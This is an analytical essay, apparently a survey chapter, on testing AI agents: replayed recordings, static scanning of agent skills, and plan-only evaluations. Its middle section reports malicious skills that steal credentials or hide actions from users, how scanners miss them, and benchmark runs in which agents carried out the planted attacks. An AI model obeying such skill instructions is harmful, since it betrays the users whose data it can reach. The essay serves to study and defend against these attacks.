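A recording contains what happened after the original actions, so the stored next step may no longer apply if the agent does something else. For example, in the original run, the refund tool paid $4,821 and the model then told the customer that the refund was on its way. In the test, the repaired tool blocks the payment. If the test still serves the recorded closing message, the customer receives confirmation of a refund that never happened.

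A check on the refund tool alone would not be affected, but a check on the closing message would be meaningless because the model wrote that message in response to a different result. Chronicle's benchmark avoids the contradiction by running the second model call live, but with a real model, that part of the test can again vary between runs.

The problem is greater for agents that use websites, because they have many possible actions at every step. Mind2Web, a benchmark from 2023, contains saved copies of the web pages that a person visited while completing each task. Suppose the person found a cheap hotel by opening the filter menu, but an agent types the price limit into the search box instead. That might work on the real site, but the benchmark has no saved page showing the result. Xue, Qi and colleagues explain in *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) that an agent in this setting can't explore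 and can only follow the recorded route.

Xue and colleagues built a benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live websites. They tested six agents and had people judge the results. OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%. The other four scored between 28.0% and 30.7%.

These scores were far below the figures of up to about 90% that developers had reported on an earlier benchmark, WebVoyager. Xue and colleagues attribute the gap to WebVoyager's easy tasks and unreliable automatic grading. An agent that only searched Google and opened a result completed 51% of a sample of WebVoyager's tasks, compared with 22% of a sample of theirs. Both benchmarks use live websites, so the comparison does not measure how much a recorded website raises or lowers an agent's score. Measuring that would require the same agents to attempt the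 same tasks on saved pages and on the live sites.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) later ran 22 combinations of software and model on the same live benchmark. The best, the SeeAct agent with GPT-5, scored 42.3%. This is lower than Operator's 61.3%, but it does not show that agents got worse, because the leaderboard did not test Operator and live scores are hard to compare over time as websites change. All of these models are now old.

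Researchers on self-driving cars studied the same problem earlier, using recorded traffic. *NuPlan* (2021) introduced a benchmark with three tests for a planner, the software that decides where a car should go. In the "open-loop" test, the planner predicts the car's path but does not steer, so the recording continues as it happened. In the two "closed-loop" tests, the planner steers a simulated car. The surrounding cars repeat their recorded movements in one of these tests and react to the simulated car in the other.

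*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten et al., 2023) compares several planners on these tests. All scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| Planner | Predicts the human driver's path | Steers among recorded cars | Steers among reacting cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 93 | 92 |
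| Repeat of the human's recorded path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

PDM-Open predicted the human driver's actions well but drove badly. In one example, it predicted a path close to the human's, but when it had to steer, small errors accumulated until the car left the road. Errors could not accumulate this way in the recorded test, because the test reset the car to the human's position at every step. PDM-Closed, which follows simple driving rules, sometimes chose a different lane from the human. This lowered its prediction score but did not make its driving worse.

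Dauner and colleagues found a negative correlation between prediction scores and driving scores among the planners they tested, but the results for their third planner, PDM-Hybrid, show that this is not a general law. PDM-Hybrid takes PDM-Closed's path and changes only the part more than two seconds ahead. The simulated car's controller never uses that part, so the driving stayed the same while the prediction score doubled from 42 to 84. A developer who looked only at the recorded test would have wrongly concluded that the planner had greatly improved.

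In the last row of the table, the car repeats the human driver's movements exactly in both steering tests, but it scores 94 among the recorded cars and 80 among cars that react. The human's movements suited the traffic that day, and they may bring the car too close to other cars that behave differently.

A recorded environment can also produce false failures. The 2021 nuPlan paper notes that when the tested car leaves the recorded path, the surrounding cars may drive into it because they are only repeating old movements. A developer who counted all of these collisions as planner errors would reject good software.

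The closed-loop scores come from a simulator, so they are also an imperfect standard. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) warns that the simulated cars follow nearly the same rules as one of the rule-based planners, which may give that planner an unfair advantage. PDM-Closed extends that planner. The comparison still shows that a high score on a recording does not mean a system can handle the consequences of its own actions.

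### Stale recordings

Recordings also go out of date. Xue and colleagues checked 650 of the original Mind2Web tasks about two years after the benchmark appeared, and 47% were no longer possible or had outdated solutions. Saved pages still load long after the real site has changed, so a test that uses them can't show that a task is out of date. Live benchmarks also need maintenance as sites change, but their broken tasks are easier to notice. In *WebRetriever*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) use 800 live websites and plan to replace any task that stops working with a new one of similar difficulty.

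Some changes to an agent are easy to detect, such as an added or skipped call. Chronicle returns the recorded answers for a boundary in order, one for each crossing. If the recording contains one order lookup and the new code makes two, Chronicle has no answer for the second and the test fails. The test also fails if the new code skips the lookup. The developer then knows that the recording no longer fits and can make a new one.

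This check counts crossings separately for each boundary, so it misses changes in their order. Suppose a new version of the refund agent issues the refund before looking up the order. This is a serious fault, but the agent still makes one lookup and one refund, so the count check passes if both are stubbed. Chawla and Koul say that a fingerprint of the whole sequence would detect such changes with little overhead, but the version they tested does not have one. The count check also misses a changed prompt if the number of calls stays the same. Bernstein's fingerprint includes the prompt, so it detects that change.

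Neither check can detect a change in the outside world. If the real refund service switches from dollars to cents, the agent still sends the same requests, so they match the recording and every test passes. A developer can discover the problem only by calling the real service again. Dates can also make a test fail when nobody has changed the code. If the refund tool refuses orders more than 30 days old and runs live in the test, a recorded order from last week will cause a failure in about three weeks.

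Some tools can add to a recording without replacing it. For example, Node.js's *SnapshotAgent* has an "update" mode that returns stored responses and records any that are missing. This is convenient, but the file can end up with an order from March and a refund from June, a combination that never occurred. Replacing the whole recording avoids this.

Re-recording an ordinary successful conversation is easy, but re-recording an incident may destroy the test, because the model will probably write the correct amount this time. The old recording is still useful for checking the refund tool, which should block a payment of $4,821 whichever model requests it. But if the request format changes, the developer has to edit the stored answer by hand or run the model until it makes the mistake again. An edited answer is partly invented, like the hand-written mocks that the recording was meant to replace.

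## Static analysis: reading code, configuration and instructions

Reading the refund tool's code shows how it handles every order, whereas a recorded test covers only the amounts in its recordings.

### What there is to read

A developer can examine most of the refund agent before it handles any messages. The harness code determines what happens to each model output. Every tool has a schema, a short description that gives the model the tool's name, purpose and arguments. If the schema describes the refund amount only as "a number", it allows a refund of 4,821. Permissions determine which accounts and files the tools can access, and a key that allows refunds may also allow closing customer accounts. The prompt contains the company's instructions.

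Many agents also load skills. A skill is a folder with an instruction file, SKILL.md, and often some scripts. The agent follows the instructions and may run the scripts, with whatever access it already has. A company could write its own skill for handling damaged goods or download one from a public marketplace. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that one marketplace, SkillsMP, lists over four million skill files.

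Researchers can download and run thousands of skills, so the largest comparisons of static findings with execution use skills. Most of these studies look for malicious skills, written to steal passwords or otherwise harm the user. The refund agent's fault is unintentional, so the detection rates below don't apply to it directly, but the difficulty of inferring behaviour from files is much the same.

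### Rules, data flow and model review

The simplest scanners use rules to search files for patterns, such as code that opens a password file, and list each match with its location and severity. They are fast and give the same result every time, but they don't consider the purpose of the text they match. Yang and colleagues describe a rule that treats the word "ignore" as a sign of an attempt to override the agent's instructions, so it could flag a harmless sentence like "ignore blank rows".

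Data-flow tracing follows a value through the code from where it enters to where it could do damage. In the refund agent, the amount enters in the model's output and ends in a call to the payment service. The tracer reports this path if no check lies along it. A path is better evidence than two separate matches, because a script that reads an access key and opens a website may be harmless, but a path from the key to an outside address needs an explanation.

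In model-based review, the tester gives a language model the files and a list of things to look for. The model returns written findings, usually with severities and often with an overall verdict. Unlike a simple rule, it can consider whether a sensitive operation fits the skill's purpose. This is still static evidence because the model only reads the files and never does the agent's job. It is less repeatable than rule matching. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) repeated 89 scans that used a model and got the same verdict 84% of the time.

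Most scanners combine several methods. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsMetric*, add up five stage scores:

$$S = 0.15s_1 + 0.20s_2 + 0.30s_3 + 0.15s_4 + 0.10s_5 + b$$

The stages check for dangerous patterns ($s_1$), unusual statistics in the text ($s_2$), suspicious data paths ($s_3$), odd combinations of software libraries ($s_4$) and differences between what a skill claims to do and what its code does ($s_5$). The bonus $b$ is 5 or 10 points when several stages find something. Each stage score runs from 0 to 100, and SkillsMetric flags a skill at a total of 25. A complete data path adds 30 points, which is enough by itself to flag a skill, while the largest possible difference between claim and code adds only 10. Chen and colleagues chose these weights by hand.

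SkillsMetric scored the instruction files of 138,133 real skills at 142 per second and flagged 1.75%. When Chen and colleagues inspected the highest-scoring skills, they found mostly legitimate security tools, which need to do things that look dangerous. SkillsMetric caught 62% of 266 malicious skills that the team had made, and did worst where the harmful actions looked like ordinary work.

A scanner's verdict also depends on the rule that turns findings into a verdict. Cisco's skill-scanner blocks a skill if any finding has a high severity, and its model can add to the findings from its detection rules but can't remove any. NVIDIA's skillspector has a model review all the findings and drop those it doesn't confirm. This removes false alarms but can also remove correct findings. Yang and colleagues found that in several missed attacks, a detector picked up the malicious behaviour but then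 rated it too low or dismissed it.

### Present, reachable, used

Suppose a reviewer finds a function in the refund agent's code that deletes a customer's account. This shows that the capability is present, but it is reachable only if the model's output can trigger the function and the access key permits the deletion. Even then, whether the agent will ever delete an account depends on the model, the prompt and the customers.

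Static analysis gives good evidence that a capability is present, and often that it is reachable, but it can only suggest that the agent uses it. A test run can show use directly, but it can't rule out capabilities the agent didn't use. A single deletion in a test proves that the delete function exists and that the agent can reach it, but the function may still be there and reachable if 300 test conversations pass without a deletion.

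Pandey and colleagues measured both static evidence and live behaviour for 6,309 skills from two marketplaces. Half of the skills had files containing evidence that the skill could run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). When an agent used each skill once in a sandbox (an isolated test computer), the log contained a shell command for 518 skills, or about one in twelve. A gap like this is expected because one session runs only a few of the paths through a skill's code.

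The one-in-twelve figure is doubtful. The team also ran a control session for a smaller group of skills, and shell commands appeared in the control for every skill. In addition, exactly 518 skills were logged as reading the system's environment settings, the same number of skills that a different model had scanned. This may be a coincidence, or one batch may have recorded these reads for every skill and the other batches for none.

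Skill authors can list tools in the header of SKILL.md, but these lists are a poor guide to what a skill can do. Only 770 of the 6,061 skills with a readable header listed any tools. Pandey and colleagues compared these lists with the capabilities their scanner inferred from the files. Of the 770 lists, 457 (59%) left out at least one kind of capability, most often shell commands or network access. Another 147 left nothing out but included capabilities the scanner did not infer, and 166 matched. The comparison leaves out access to passwords and keys because the format has no way to declare it.

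The 59% is an average of very different rates on two marketplaces, 88% on ClawHub and 31% on SkillsMP. It also depends on the scanner correctly identifying what the files can do. The runs give the figure some support, since 91 of the 770 skills used a capability that the format can express, and 54 of those used one they had not declared.

The field that lists a skill's tools doesn't restrict which ones an agent can use. The agent can use a listed tool without asking the user for confirmation, and it must still ask before using any other. Leaving a tool out therefore misleads a reviewer but doesn't give the skill hidden access. Listing an unnecessary tool removes the safeguard of user confirmation for that tool. Of the 770 skills, 304 listed unnecessary tools, and 157 of those also left tools out.

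### From 98,380 skills to 157

In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used static analysis to choose which skills to run. They collected 98,380 skills from two registries in January 2026 and searched them for 14 suspicious patterns, using a language model to help read the instructions. This left 4,287 candidates. They ran each one in an isolated container with a 60-second limit and fake passwords as bait. Monitoring flagged 762, and two researchers reviewed those and confirmed 157 as malicious.

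The confirmation rate is 157 / 4,287, or 3.7%. That is useful for triage, because at one minute per skill, running all 98,380 one after another would take 68 days, while running only the candidates takes three. But the candidate list would be a terrible basis for removing skills, since a marketplace that removed every candidate would take down 26 unconfirmed skills for each confirmed one.

Malicious skills are rare, so even a fairly accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms, as with the grader of production logs. The most accurate combination that Yang and colleagues tested, the scanner skill-vetter with the model Qwen3.6, missed 7.0% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless ones. In their test set, 60% of the skills were malicious. If a marketplace instead had 100,000 skills and 160 were malicious, roughly the share that Liu and colleagues confirmed, the same combination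 would catch about 149 of them and flag about 6,290 harmless skills. Only 2.3% of its alarms would be correct.

Scanners in actual use flag many skills. Yang and colleagues collected the published scan results for about 84,000 skills on ClawHub and found that skillspector recommended against installing 45.8% of them.

However, the 3.7% excludes any malicious skill that did nothing suspicious in 60 seconds, so it does not measure the share of flagged skills that are malicious. Liu and colleagues had two researchers read a random sample of 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates. The researchers classified 93.2% as containing triggers that had not gone off during the run, 4.9% as legitimate security tools and 1.9% as attacks that need more than one session.

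An appendix calls the 93.2% "dormant malware". If that is right, about 3,900 of the unconfirmed skills are malicious, the static search was correct about 95% of the time, and the short test run would have missed most of the malware. I doubt the evidence supports this. Nobody saw these triggers go off, so the classification rests on rereading the code, and elsewhere the paper says only that the unconfirmed candidates include "an unknown number" of dormant threats. The evidence shows only that the true share of malicious skills among the candidates is between 3.7% and 95%.

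Yang and colleagues rechecked the 157 skills under a definition that requires clear malicious intent. They kept 95 as malicious and counted 34 as benign and 28 as risky or uncertain, which lowers the confirmation rate to 2.2%. However, the registries removed all 157 after Liu and colleagues reported them, and Liu and colleagues treat the removals as independent support for their verdicts. That support is fairly weak, since a registry may well remove a skill that is merely risky.

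### Running skills without filtering them first

Liu and colleagues put only the flagged candidates through their full sandbox procedure, so the study can't show how much the static search missed. Pandey and colleagues avoided this problem by running all but three of their 6,309 skills, whether or not the scanner had found anything. A language model, usually Claude Haiku 4.5, read each skill's files. An agent then used the skill in a sandbox, and in most cases a model from another company, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, judged the log.

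They counted two kinds of finding. A "threat" is evidence of malicious intent. A "risk" is a dangerous level of access whatever the intent, such as access to private data together with a way to send it out.

| Flagged by | Threat | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both reading and running | 11 | 978 |
| Reading only | 292 | 1,653 |
| Running only | 33 | 708 |
| Either | 336 | 3,339 |

Of the skills that reading or running flagged as a threat, both methods flagged 3%. Of those that either flagged as a risk, both flagged 29%. If each method had flagged as many skills as it did, but independently of the other, they would have agreed by chance on about 2 threats and 703 risks. The actual overlap is larger in both cases, but for risks it is only about 40% larger, so a risk flag from the scanner only weakly predicts that the run will flag the same skill.

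Pandey and colleagues argue that the two methods detect different things, and the types of finding support this. Reading the files flagged 703 skills for using unvetted outside components, while running the skills flagged only one, probably because such a component is visible in the files even if the session never loads it. Running the skills more often found problems that spread beyond the part of the system where they began (730 skills against 526). The counts show the direction of each difference better than its size, because the findings come from different kinds of evidence.

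The cause of the behaviour in a log is also hard to determine. If the agent reads a password while a skill is loaded, it might have done so without the skill. Most skills ran only once, with no control session. To reduce the problem, the team discarded any process or tool that appeared in at least half of the logs. This removes the agent's most common routine actions, but if it opens a web page on its own in 10% of sessions, those visits stay in the data.

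For the counts in the table, the judge examined each skill's own log, so each flag refers to something in that log. The skill may not have caused it, which would inflate 708 as a count of risky skills that the scanner missed. A single session leaves most of a skill's code untested, which lowers the count. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so 708 is neither an upper nor a lower limit.

The 33 threats that only the run detected are weak evidence of missed attacks. The run flagged only three types of threat, two of which were already known to cause false alarms. In a separate check, reviewers read every file of 140 skills that had been judged benign and found no missed threat. By the rule for clean runs, this puts the rate of missed threats below about 2.1%, which still allows for up to about 125 among the 5,971 benign skills. The reviewers only read the files, so they could also have missed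 a threat that appears only in use.

Pandey and colleagues work mainly at Metano Labs, which built the scanner. No outside group has evaluated the scanner, and the team had not finished reviewing the flagged skills when they published. The 303 threats found by static analysis are therefore the scanner's classifications, which have not been fully verified.

### Tests with known answers

Scanner errors are easier to count when the tester already knows which skills are malicious. Zhuang, Xing and colleagues (2026) built 141 tasks for *AgentTrap*, each giving an agent an ordinary request and an installed skill. The skill is malicious in 91 tasks and harmless in the other 50. Before running anything, they gave the skill files to several scanners.

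| Scanner | Malicious tasks flagged (of 91) | Harmless tasks flagged (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 0 | 0 |
| Cisco, rules | 26 | 5 |
| MalBench, rules | 31 | 7 |
| MalBench, rules and model | 44 | 3 |
| SkillScan, rules and model | 50 | 4 |
| AgentTrap's own model judge | 80 | 2 |

VirusTotal checks files with antivirus engines, which mostly look for known malicious code. The best outside scanner flagged 50 of the 91 malicious tasks. AgentTrap's own judge did far better, but the same team built most of the tasks and wrote the judge's prompt, partly from its analysis of likely attacks. I expect the judge's score to drop on skills from other sources.

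Zhuang and colleagues then had different agents attempt the tasks in a sandbox. With a simple set of tools, the model Kimi K2.6 carried out the attack in 75 of the 91 malicious tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 17. The results also depended on the software around the model. When Sonnet ran inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it blocked more attacks (56 instead of 30) but also carried out more (33 instead of 17). Both counts could rise because 39 of the simpler runs had shown no sign of an attack, while all but two runs in Claude Code reached a clear result.

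The skill files were the same in all of these runs, so the static findings were too. A scanner can correctly flag a skill as malicious and still be unable to predict whether a particular agent will follow the skill's instructions. These runs used dummy credentials and imitation services, so their results may not match real use either.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, tested a different static question, namely whether an agent has capabilities that its stated task doesn't need. An order-tracking agent that can also issue refunds would be an example. They scored each method with F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flags that are correct) with recall $R$ (the share of unneeded capabilities that the method flags):

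$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Flagging every capability gives a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.601 on CatchBench's 1,187 configurations, which implies that about 43% of the capabilities were unneeded. The rule-based scanner scored 0.654 with a recall of 0.910, so about 51% of its flags were correct. On the 1,182 configurations that both methods judged, a model judge scored 0.695 and the scanner scored 0.648. The judge's lead is small but probably real, with a 95% interval of 0.021 to 0.074.

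These scores depend on the labels. For three of the six sources of configurations, a capability counted as unneeded if two other language models agreed that it was, so the judge's score partly measures agreement between models. For another source, any capability the agent had not used in a recorded run counted as unneeded, although a coding agent that deletes no files in one run may need to delete one in the next. On that source, no method did better than flagging every capability.

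In the injecagent source, every configuration listed first the one tool the task needed, then the unneeded tools. Zhao and colleagues wrote a rule that keeps the first tool and flags the rest, without looking at what the tools do. It found all 510 unneeded capabilities with no false alarms, for an F1 of 1.000. The model judge scored 0.990 on this source, compared with 0.362 to 0.744 on the sources that models had labelled. The judge's high score may reflect the order of the list rather than any understanding of the tools. Zhao and colleagues regard only two of the six sources as real evidence about which method is better.

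A scanner's score can depend heavily on the model it uses, so the scanner's name alone doesn't identify what produced the score. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard scored an F1 of 0.16 with DeepSeek-V4 and 0.79 with Qwen3.6 on the 95 malicious and 34 benign skills that Yang and colleagues kept from the disputed 157. A company that changes its scanner's model should retest the scanner.

### Where reading is stronger than running

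Reading can cover code that no test has run. Suppose the refund agent has separate code for orders in a foreign currency, and such an order comes up once in 5,000 conversations. A test of 300 conversations has a 94% chance of never running that code, but a reviewer can read it as easily as any other part of the program.

Pandey and colleagues found a real example while checking for missed threats. Several skills included a setup script that changes the agent's permanent settings, but no other file in the skill mentioned it, so the agent in the sandbox never ran it. Their scanner also missed these scripts because it had no check for them, and a person found them by reading the files. A static tool can only report what it was written to detect, unless a reviewing model happens to flag something else.

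Reading ordinary code can sometimes prove a claim about its behaviour. Suppose all refunds go through one function, which looks up the order's price in the database and rejects any request for more. Then no single refund can exceed the price of its order, whatever the customer writes or the model outputs. Test runs can't establish this, because even after 300 runs without an error, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1%.

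The proof does not rule out every refund error. If the agent can refund the same lamp twice, each 39-dollar payment passes the check and the company still loses money. The check also lets the model pay 4 dollars instead of 39. The proof fails if other code can call the payment service directly, or if the company is running a different version of the code from the one the reviewer read.

Programs can do many such checks. A type checker, for example, can rule out passing text where the code needs a number. But computer scientists have proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether a given line will ever run. Practical tools therefore raise some false alarms, miss some problems, or do both.

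Static checks can also catch changes that a recorded test misses, such as the accidental rise in the refund limit from 100 to 1,000 dollars. Anyone who reads the change can see the new limit, and a program can compare it with the approved value every time the code changes, without calling a model.

A reviewer can confirm that the prompt contains the sentence "Never use the order number as the refund amount", but the model may not follow that instruction. If the refund function enforces the rule, the company can rely on it without knowing anything about the model.

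## Planning-only tests: judging what an agent says it will do

To find out whether an agent will follow its instructions, a tester can ask it what it intends to do. No tools run, so a bad plan does no damage and the only cost is the model call. The answer's usefulness depends on how closely the agent's later actions match it.

### Four kinds of stated intention

A full plan lists every step before the agent takes the first one. For the broken lamp, it might read: "Look up order 4821, refund the price the customer paid, then confirm the refund by message."

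A proposed next action covers less of the task than a full plan but is more exact. The tester gives the model the conversation so far, including a recorded result from the order lookup, and asks for the next tool call. That call must contain an amount, so the tester can see whether the model writes 39 or 4821. The full plan contains no amount, so it looks correct either way.

In a dry run, the agent works in its normal loop, but the harness logs each action instead of carrying it out. When the model requests a refund, the harness records the request without issuing the refund. The loop still needs a reply to that request. If the harness returns "refund complete", every later step depends on an invented result, and the dry run has become a small simulation.

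The tester can also ask a question, such as "What would you do if a customer wanted more than the order cost?" or "Does company policy allow this refund?" This test is the easiest to run and the least like the agent's job. The harness doesn't use the answer, and the model may more easily recognise such a question as a test.

### How to score a plan

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 4,209 planning cases without running any tools. In 1,109 cases, the model writes a full plan with a list of tool calls. In another 900, it receives part of a recorded run and predicts the next one, two or three actions. The remaining cases add irrelevant tools, break a tool or set an impossible task.

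A language model judges each answer in three ways. It first labels the plan correct or incorrect, where correct means the plan would work and meet every requirement. It also gives a grade of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. A nearly perfect plan with one minor error gets 0.8, and a plan that has the main idea but misses a key part gets 0.6. Finally, it marks which of six types of error the plan contains. The examples below are invented.

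| Type of error | Example in a refund plan |
|---|---|
| Misunderstood goal | Sends a new lamp when the customer asked for money back |
| Incomplete task, or stopping too early | Tells the customer the case is closed without issuing the refund |
| Broken constraint | Skips the photograph that company rules require |
| Faulty logic | Issues the refund before looking up the price |
| Misused tool | Gives the lookup tool a name when it needs an order number |
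| Hallucination | Calls a tool that does not exist |

The judge has a reference plan for comparison but is instructed to accept any other plan that would also work. It is instructed to grade single steps much more strictly, counting any doubt as an error.

The grade shows how badly a plan failed. GPT-4o's full plans were correct in 19.5% of cases, but their average grade was 0.62. If every correct plan got a 1, the incorrect ones averaged about 0.53, which means many of them contained a good part of the solution. GPT-5's plans were correct in 74.5% of cases, with an average grade of 0.91.

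In the benchmark, the model can describe a value that will come from an earlier step, such as "the price returned by the lookup", and must assume that every tool works. A perfect full plan therefore doesn't show whether the agent will fill in the right amount, or what it will do if the payment service is down.

Planning-only tests are better at revealing when a model doesn't notice that a task is impossible. When Sun and colleagues removed tools that a task needed, GPT-5 recognised the problem and refused in 75% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 16%. A developer can learn this without running an agent on a task it can't finish. In a live run, the model might still discover the missing tool through an error message from the harness.

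### Full plans and single steps

Every model scored higher on next actions than on full plans. The difference was small for GPT-5 (77.4% vs. 74.5%) and large for GPT-4o (57.6% vs. 19.5%).

However, these two scores are not on the same scale. The benchmark's expanded tasks average about 12 steps. If GPT-5 had a 77.4% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, it would get a 12-step plan right about 5% of the time. Even if each prediction covered three steps, the figure would be only 36%. Its actual score of 74.5% is much higher, probably because the judge is stricter with single steps, which must also contain exact values.

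Irrelevant tools lowered scores more on full plans than on next actions. Sun and colleagues added between two and ten tools that fit the subject of a task but don't help with it, such as one that fetches a company's logo when the task is to analyse its shares. GPT-5's score fell by 22.0 points on full plans and 6.7 on next actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by 12.3 and 0.9 points, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell by 7.3 points on full plans but rose by 2.9 on next actions.

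A full plan offers many more chances to pick a wrong tool, and one bad choice fails the whole plan. The judge also counts any use of an irrelevant tool as an error, even if it is harmless. GPT-5 used such tools 115 times across 750 full plans. If each use made a different plan fail, this would account for about 15 points of the 22-point drop. In a live run, an unnecessary logo would waste a second or two and the analysis could still be right, so the drop may overstate how many tasks GPT-5 would fail.

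Many agents choose one action at a time without ever writing a full plan, and for them the 6.7-point figure is the more relevant warning.

### Does a better plan lead to a better run?

Sun and colleagues also ran some plans. They used 200 tasks from ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for agents that use tools, and 200 from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench that also has simulated customers. Three models attempted each task in three ways. In the "direct" runs, the model started work without a plan. In the "plan first" runs, it wrote a full plan and then carried it out. In the "refined" runs, it revised that same plan after criticism from Gemini 3 Pro and carried out the new version.

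ToolSandbox scores each run out of 100 for how closely it matches the expected one. τ²-bench gives an average reward between 0 and 1. The last column shows the share of plans the judge considered correct before and after the revision.

| Tasks and model | Direct | Plan first | Refined | Correct plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox, GPT-4o | 76.3 | 79.2 | 83.3 | 61.5% → 84.5% |
| ToolSandbox, Qwen3-VL-235B | 80.7 | 79.1 | 84.6 | 75.5% → 88.0% |
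| ToolSandbox, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.5 | 86.0 | 89.4 | 81.5% → 92.0% |
| τ²-bench, GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 35.0% → 65.5% |
| τ²-bench, Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 32.5% → 62.5% |
| τ²-bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 43.0% → 83.5% |

The refined plans did better than the original ones in all six comparisons. With 200 tasks, a single difference of 0.07 in reward could be due to chance, but six results in the same direction make a real improvement likely.

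This shows that correcting a plan helps, but not that a plan's score predicts whether the agent will succeed, because the comparison uses averages and doesn't match each plan's score with the result of its own task. If each τ²-bench task earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, the averages imply many mismatches. GPT-4o's first plans were correct in 35% of tasks, but its average reward was 0.56, so at least 21% of tasks succeeded with a plan that the judge had rejected. After the revision, 83.5% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's plans were correct, but its average reward was 0.69, so at least 14.5% of tasks failed despite a correct plan.

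The plans also improved much more than the runs did. On τ²-bench, Qwen3-VL's share of correct plans rose by 30 points, while its reward rose by 0.03.

The critic, Gemini 3 Pro, could see the reference solution or the conditions for success, which a company's reviewer would not have. It was told not to reveal them, and it returned only a grade, the types of error and an explanation. But an explanation like "the plan never checks who the customer is" can help a lot, and a critic without the answers might have missed the omission. The model also never revised its plan without this critic, so some of the gain may come from having a second try.

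Asking for a plan can change what the agent does. Qwen3-VL's reward on τ²-bench rose from 0.47 to 0.58 when it planned first, while its ToolSandbox score fell slightly. If the refund agent normally works without a plan, a test that asks for one may not show how it normally behaves.

### How often agents follow their plans

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, compared three ways of running an agent:

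- **No plan:** The agent chooses one action at a time, using the result of the last one. This common design is called ReAct.
- **A plan in the prompt:** The model picks a style of planning and writes a plan. The same one-action-at-a-time agent then receives the plan as part of its prompt, but nothing makes it follow the plan.
- **A binding plan:** The model picks a style of planning, and ordinary software passes the task to a program built for that style. The program controls the order of the work.

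A rule-based checker compared the plan in the prompt with the agent's actions. It removed text from the plan that didn't describe an action, then looked for an action to match each step left. A plan counted as followed only if every remaining step had a match and the matches came in the planned order. Extra actions in between were allowed.

The team ran three models on four sets of tasks: Mind2Web's saved web pages, the software problems in SWE-bench Verified, ALFWorld (a text-based game about household chores) and WebArena (a set of imitation websites). The table gives the share of runs that followed the plan.

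| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22–45% for three of these sets, but the full range across all four is 12.1% to 67.9%.

Agents followed long plans much less often than short ones. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 followed 73.3% of its plans with fewer than four steps, 39.2% of those with four or five, 10.0% of those with eight to ten, and 5.9% of those with more than ten.

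Some of this decline comes from the rule itself. Suppose an agent carries out every step and the checker recognises each one 90% of the time. A three-step plan would then pass 73% of the time and a ten-step plan only 35%. Oota and colleagues measured just 10.0% for plans of eight to ten steps, so a constant rate of missed matches can't explain the whole decline. Longer plans probably also belong to harder tasks.

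Even people find it hard to judge whether an agent followed a plan. Two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The checker agreed with each of them about as well, at 0.31 and 0.34. The percentages in the table are therefore rough.

An agent can also be right to depart from its plan. If the refund agent looks up the order and finds that a colleague has already refunded it, the agent should stop, but the checker would record a missing step. Likewise, an agent that planned to search a drawer and then a cupboard for a mug has no reason to open the cupboard once it finds the mug in the drawer. A low rate of following plans means that plans predict the agent's actions poorly, but not that every departure was a mistake.

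### Plan scores and success on the same task

Oota and colleagues also checked whether the agent succeeded more often on tasks where its plan scored well, which the averages from ToolSandbox and τ²-bench don't show. On ALFWorld, a model graded each plan from 0 to 3 for how well it suited the task. The team then correlated this grade with success across 134 tasks, for each combination of two models, five ways of running the agent and two sets of runs. The 20 correlations ranged from −0.061 to 0.181, and 11 were negative. Even at 0.181, the plan's grade would account for only about 3% of the variation in success.

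The averages suggest the same conclusion. DeepSeek-V4's plans averaged 2.84 out of 3 when they were only part of the prompt, and the agent completed 48% of its tasks. With a program that tried several plans, the plans averaged 2.53, but the agent completed about 91% of its tasks.

This is fairly strong evidence against using such a grade to predict success on ALFWorld. It's weaker evidence that plans don't matter, because most average grades were close to the maximum and the judge was a fairly small model, Gemma-4-26B. The judge may have been unable to tell a good plan from a mediocre one. A stricter judge with a reference solution, like the one in the Agent Planning Benchmark, might do better.

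### Plans that the agent has to follow

Binding the agent to its plan raised success a lot on ALFWorld. These are DeepSeek-V4's results:

| How the agent works | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No plan | 44.0% |
| Plan in the prompt, which the agent may ignore | 48.0% |
| Binding: fixed plan with no changes | 55.6% |
| Binding: one step at a time, revising the rest | 63.3% |
| Binding: subgoals divided among workers | 84.0% |
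| Binding: several plans tried, best result kept | 91.8% |
| Binding: model chooses one of these four styles | 72.1% |

The headline improvement is from 0.48 with the plan in the prompt to 0.92 with the program that tries several plans. Because that program gets several attempts at each task, Oota and colleagues also gave the agent without a plan three attempts and had the same judge pick the best. Across the three models, the program still completed 12 to 38 percentage points more of the ALFWorld tasks, so extra attempts explain only part of its lead.

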